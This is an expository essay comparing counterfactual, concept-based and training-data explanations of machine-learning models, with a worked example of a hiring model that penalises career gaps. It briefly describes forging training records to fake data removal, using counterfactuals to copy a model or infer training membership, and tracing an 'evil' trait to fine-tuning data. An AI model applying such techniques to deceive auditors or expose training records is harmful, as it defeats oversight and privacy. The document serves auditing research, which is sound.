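The model that learned the mean of 0, 2 and 4 consists of just the number 2. Training on 1, 2 and 3 would have produced the same model. Both have a loss of 4.5 on a test case of 5, and no test of the finished models could distinguish them. But their training examples have different influences. If we remove the 0 and retrain, the first model's number rises to 3 and its loss falls by 2.5. If we remove the 1, the second model's number rises only to 2.5 and its loss falls by 1.375.

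Something similar can happen with neural networks. Each training step usually follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses this to replace batches in the record of a training run with others that leave out chosen examples but produce nearly the same updates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) shows that existing methods match the updates only approximately. But models with slightly different weights can still give the same answers to almost every input.

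Counterfactual and concept questions are less strictly separate. Someone who knows the screening model's answers for all 82 combinations of experience and degree can work out every counterfactual explanation and every direct effect of a degree. Total effects also require a causal graph. Similarly, the training data and the exact training procedure, including the random seed, determine the model and therefore all its answers.

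So the premise fails for someone with complete knowledge, but people receive single explanations. An applicant who learns that a degree would have got her accepted cannot work out how many others it would have helped, and if she knows only that degrees change half of all decisions, she cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

### Contribution and sensitivity

Example-based explanation also contains more than one question. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of access. Someone who can rerun the training can measure how much an example contributed to the model. Someone with saved checkpoints can trace its effect through the training run. Someone who has only the finished model and the training data cannot go back in time, so Wei and colleagues propose asking how *sensitive* the model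 is to the example:

1. Continue training the finished model on all the data, and record its output on a test case.
2. Start again from the finished model and continue training without the example.
3. Subtract the first output from the second, and average the difference over several random orders of the data.

The subtraction removes the effect of training for longer, which had distorted the retraining tests that Bae and colleagues criticised.

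This procedure takes too much computation to repeat for every example, so Wei and colleagues tested approximations on tables, images and text. Multiplying the test case's gradient by the training example's gradient sometimes worked well for a short period of further training, but got worse as it continued. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as the simpler method at its best.

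The simpler method can also measure high sensitivity to an example that contributed nothing to the model's training. For the model with the number 2, the gradient is 2 − 5 = −3 on the test case and 2 − 4 = −2 on the example 4, so the score, their product, is 6. The score is the same even if the model was trained only on 1, 2 and 3. A high score therefore can't prove that a developer trained a model on a particular document.

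Zhang, Deng and colleagues found a realistic case of this when they used TRAK, a gradient-based method, to predict how removing data would affect a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Scores from the fine-tuned model had an LDS of 0.16, slightly lower than the 0.18 for scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning.

### Do people need several answers?

If people need several kinds of explanation, combining them should help, but Hase and Bansal's composite explanations did not clearly improve students' predictions. This is weaker evidence against the need for several kinds than it seems, because the students only had to predict the model, and someone with that goal may not need to know where the model's rule came from.

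This defence leaves the third premise with little experimental support. A fair test would give people different tasks, such as appealing against a decision, comparing groups of applicants or repairing the model, and provide each kind of explanation both separately and together. Zhang, Han and colleagues also list two open problems: how to combine different kinds of scores, and when those scores contradict one another.

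### Tracing a concept to the training data

Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues introduced in February 2026, comes closest to merging two of the kinds. An ordinary influence function starts from an output, such as a reply that recommends revenge. Concept Influence starts from a concept vector v in the model's activations. If a(x) stands for the activations at one layer for a text x, the strength of the concept is

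f(x) = v · a(x),

and the influence of a training example z on it, with the same sign convention as before, is

−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This formula differs from the usual one only in replacing the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the concept's strength. The calculation still needs a text x, because how a change in the weights affects the concept depends on what the model is processing. For x, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's replies that most strongly showed the trait under study, such as being "evil".

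Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, almost exactly as long as ordinary influence functions. Neither time includes estimating the inverse Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds. This method subtracts the activations for the model's own reply to a prompt from those for the training reply, and measures how far the difference points along the concept vector. Kowal and colleagues derive it from Concept Influence by drastically simplifying the calculation, replacing the Hessian and another matrix with the identity matrix.

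In the retraining tests of Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best for "evil" on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, while training on a small subset with the highest influence scores gave a score about ten times as high. For sycophancy, however, the paper's appendix shows that projection difference did best on two of the four datasets.

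Another experiment used real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from the simplest method, which needs only the activations and the concept vector. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that this method ranked as safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its "evil" score was 0.8.

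For one reply about revenge, Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by topic. Ordinary influence functions ranked topics such as legal terms and tax relief highly, which resembled incidental details of the reply. Concept Influence ranked historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality highly. They also report that the top topic for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top topic for influence functions, but this comparison means little because Concept Influence measures changes in a concept's strength and influence functions measure changes in loss.

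Concept Influence combines two techniques to answer a new question, namely which training examples strengthened a given concept inside the model. These examples can differ from those that made a particular output more likely. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence scores was only 0.37–0.45. The method also doesn't measure how much the concept affects the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two model families, the circuits that encode a concept don't overlap with those that generate the answer. If this is common, training data could strengthen a concept without changing what the model writes. Kowal and colleagues rated the replies of retrained models, and their results show that this was not a serious problem for "evil", but other concepts would need their own tests.

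### Access, cost and privacy

The next table compares the three kinds of explanation in practice. The last column covers only influential examples, because searching for similar texts requires less access and less computation.

| | Counterfactual | Concept-based | Influential examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Running the model; gradients for some methods | Running the model for rewriting and matching; activations for erasure and concept vectors | The training data, and the model's weights or a similar stand-in |
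| Cost | Up to hundreds of model runs per answer | One rewrite per text and concept change; much less for matching | A gradient for every training document, or retraining |
| Unit of explanation | An edited input | A named property | A training document |
| Main failure | The edit doesn't change the answer, or is larger than necessary | The estimate includes the effects of other properties | The score doesn't match the effect of removing the document |
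| Privacy risk | Outsiders can copy the model or detect who was in the training data | Little studied; matches can expose real texts | Outsiders see real training records |

Influential examples pose the most direct privacy risk. If a hospital's model explains a diagnosis by showing a training record, anyone who recognises the patient learns that the patient was in the dataset. Counterfactual explanations can reveal this less directly. Allana and colleagues describe an attack that uses the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual, which can differ depending on whether the person was in the training data.

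Counterfactuals also help outsiders copy a model, because each one marks a point across the decision boundary. Suppose a competitor knows that the screening model adds up points for experience and a degree. Two minimal counterfactuals are then enough to copy its decisions. If one shows that someone without a degree needs six years of experience, and the other that a graduate needs three, the competitor can work out that a degree is worth three years. Wachter and colleagues advise giving people several different counterfactuals, but Allana and colleagues report that greater variety makes copying easier. Artificial counterfactuals leak less about individuals than real records do, but they can be less plausible and take longer to generate.

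The review has no category for concept-based explanations, so the lack of reported attacks doesn't show that they are safe. Still, an average effect over thousands of applicants probably reveals little about any one of them.

Access matters most for influential examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues studied five situations. In four of them, an outsider lacks the trained model and has to train a stand-in:

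- The outsider knows the type of architecture and can send the model queries.
- The outsider knows the type of architecture but cannot send queries.
- The outsider can send queries but doesn't know the architecture.
- The outsider has neither.

In the fifth, someone knows the full design but wants scores without training the model.

When the hidden model was the image classifier ResNet-9, a stand-in with the same design had an LDS of 0.32. A smaller relative with 1.5% as many weights reached 0.21. But ResNet-18, which has more than twice as many weights as ResNet-9 and a less similar structure, reached only 0.10. Training ResNet-18 to imitate the hidden model's outputs made the outputs more alike but raised the LDS only to 0.11. This also supports the premise that one answer does not determine the others, because models can agree more closely in their outputs while the estimates of which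 data influenced them hardly improve.

For text, even knowing the hidden model's exact design didn't help much. When the hidden model was GPT-2, a stand-in of the same design had an LDS of 0.17, and one with 3% as many weights had an LDS of 0.10.

### A model that marks down career gaps

Suppose the employer's model also subtracts 2 points for a career gap of a year or more, so that it accepts when

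years of experience + 3 × degree − 2 × gap ≥ 6.

An applicant without a degree has worked for seven of the past nine years and spent the other two caring for a parent. Her score is 5, and the model rejects her. The next table shows how several changes to her application would affect the result.

| Change | Years worked | Gap | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Yes | 5 | Reject |
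| One more year of work | 8 | Yes | 6 | Accept |
| A degree | 7 | Yes | 8 | Accept |
| No gap, first job two years later | 7 | No | 7 | Accept |
| No gap, same first job | 9 | No | 9 | Accept |

An outside auditor wants to know whether the model penalises career gaps in general. Counterfactual explanations could easily fail to show this. If the search divides each change by its field's range, the smallest change for this applicant is one more year of work. Many others near the threshold would get similar advice, so the auditor would conclude that the model rewards experience.

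The auditor can reveal the penalty by measuring the effect of a gap, which only requires running the model. Among applicants without a degree who have worked for one to ten whole years, a gap changes the decision for those with six or seven years, two of the ten possible values. But no edit to a real CV can remove a gap without changing something else. If the auditor fills the gap with work, the applicant gains 4 points, half of them for the extra experience. If the auditor instead makes her first job start two years later, she gains only the 2 points that the model had subtracted for the gap, but she also looks younger, and a language model might react to that. The auditor should therefore try both edits and report the results separately. To find out whether the penalty mainly affects women, the auditor also needs to know how common gaps are among the women and men who apply.

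Neither method shows the auditor whether the developer added the penalty on purpose or the model learned it from old hiring decisions. Influential examples might show this, but an auditor who can only send queries has neither the training data nor a reliable substitute. The weights would not be enough either. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove from them alone that a developer left out certain data, so an auditor has to inspect the training process.

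The developer can use all three kinds. Counterfactual explanations help investigate individual complaints, and measuring the effect of a gap shows how large the problem is. If the model learned from old hiring decisions, the developer may be able to use influence scores to find the rejections from which it learned the penalty. But if there were thousands of these rejections, each might have a score near zero, like the copies of the software licence. The developer would then have to remove them as a group and retrain the model.

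Concept Influence could help find the group, including applications that mention "caring for a parent" but never use the word "gap". However, it would look for examples that strengthened the model's representation of career gaps, and these could include accepted applicants with gaps. Removing their applications might make the penalty worse. If the developer had only prompted a general-purpose language model to screen CVs, there would be no hiring records to search. The penalty might come from the prompt or from pretraining documents, which are much harder to trace.

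Zhang, Han and colleagues similarly propose using feature scores to identify discriminatory patterns in biased models and data scores to find the examples responsible, but they don't test this. After retraining, the developer would have to measure the effect of a gap again, because influence scores can't be used to confirm that the penalty has gone.

The average effect of a gap is of limited use to the rejected applicant, because she can't learn from it whether the gap caused her rejection. The old hiring decisions might support a complaint, but they contain other people's personal details and don't show what would have changed the answer. Comparing her with an accepted applicant who had seven years of experience and no gap would be revealing, but it raises the same privacy problem, and the two may differ in other ways.

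When a model rejects an applicant partly because she spent two years caring for a parent, a counterfactual explanation suits her best, provided it is the right one. The explanation that she would have been accepted with one more year of work is valid, minimal and something she can act on, but it gives her no reason to suspect that the model counted the gap against her. To challenge the decision, she also needs to know that the model would have accepted her with the same experience and no gap.
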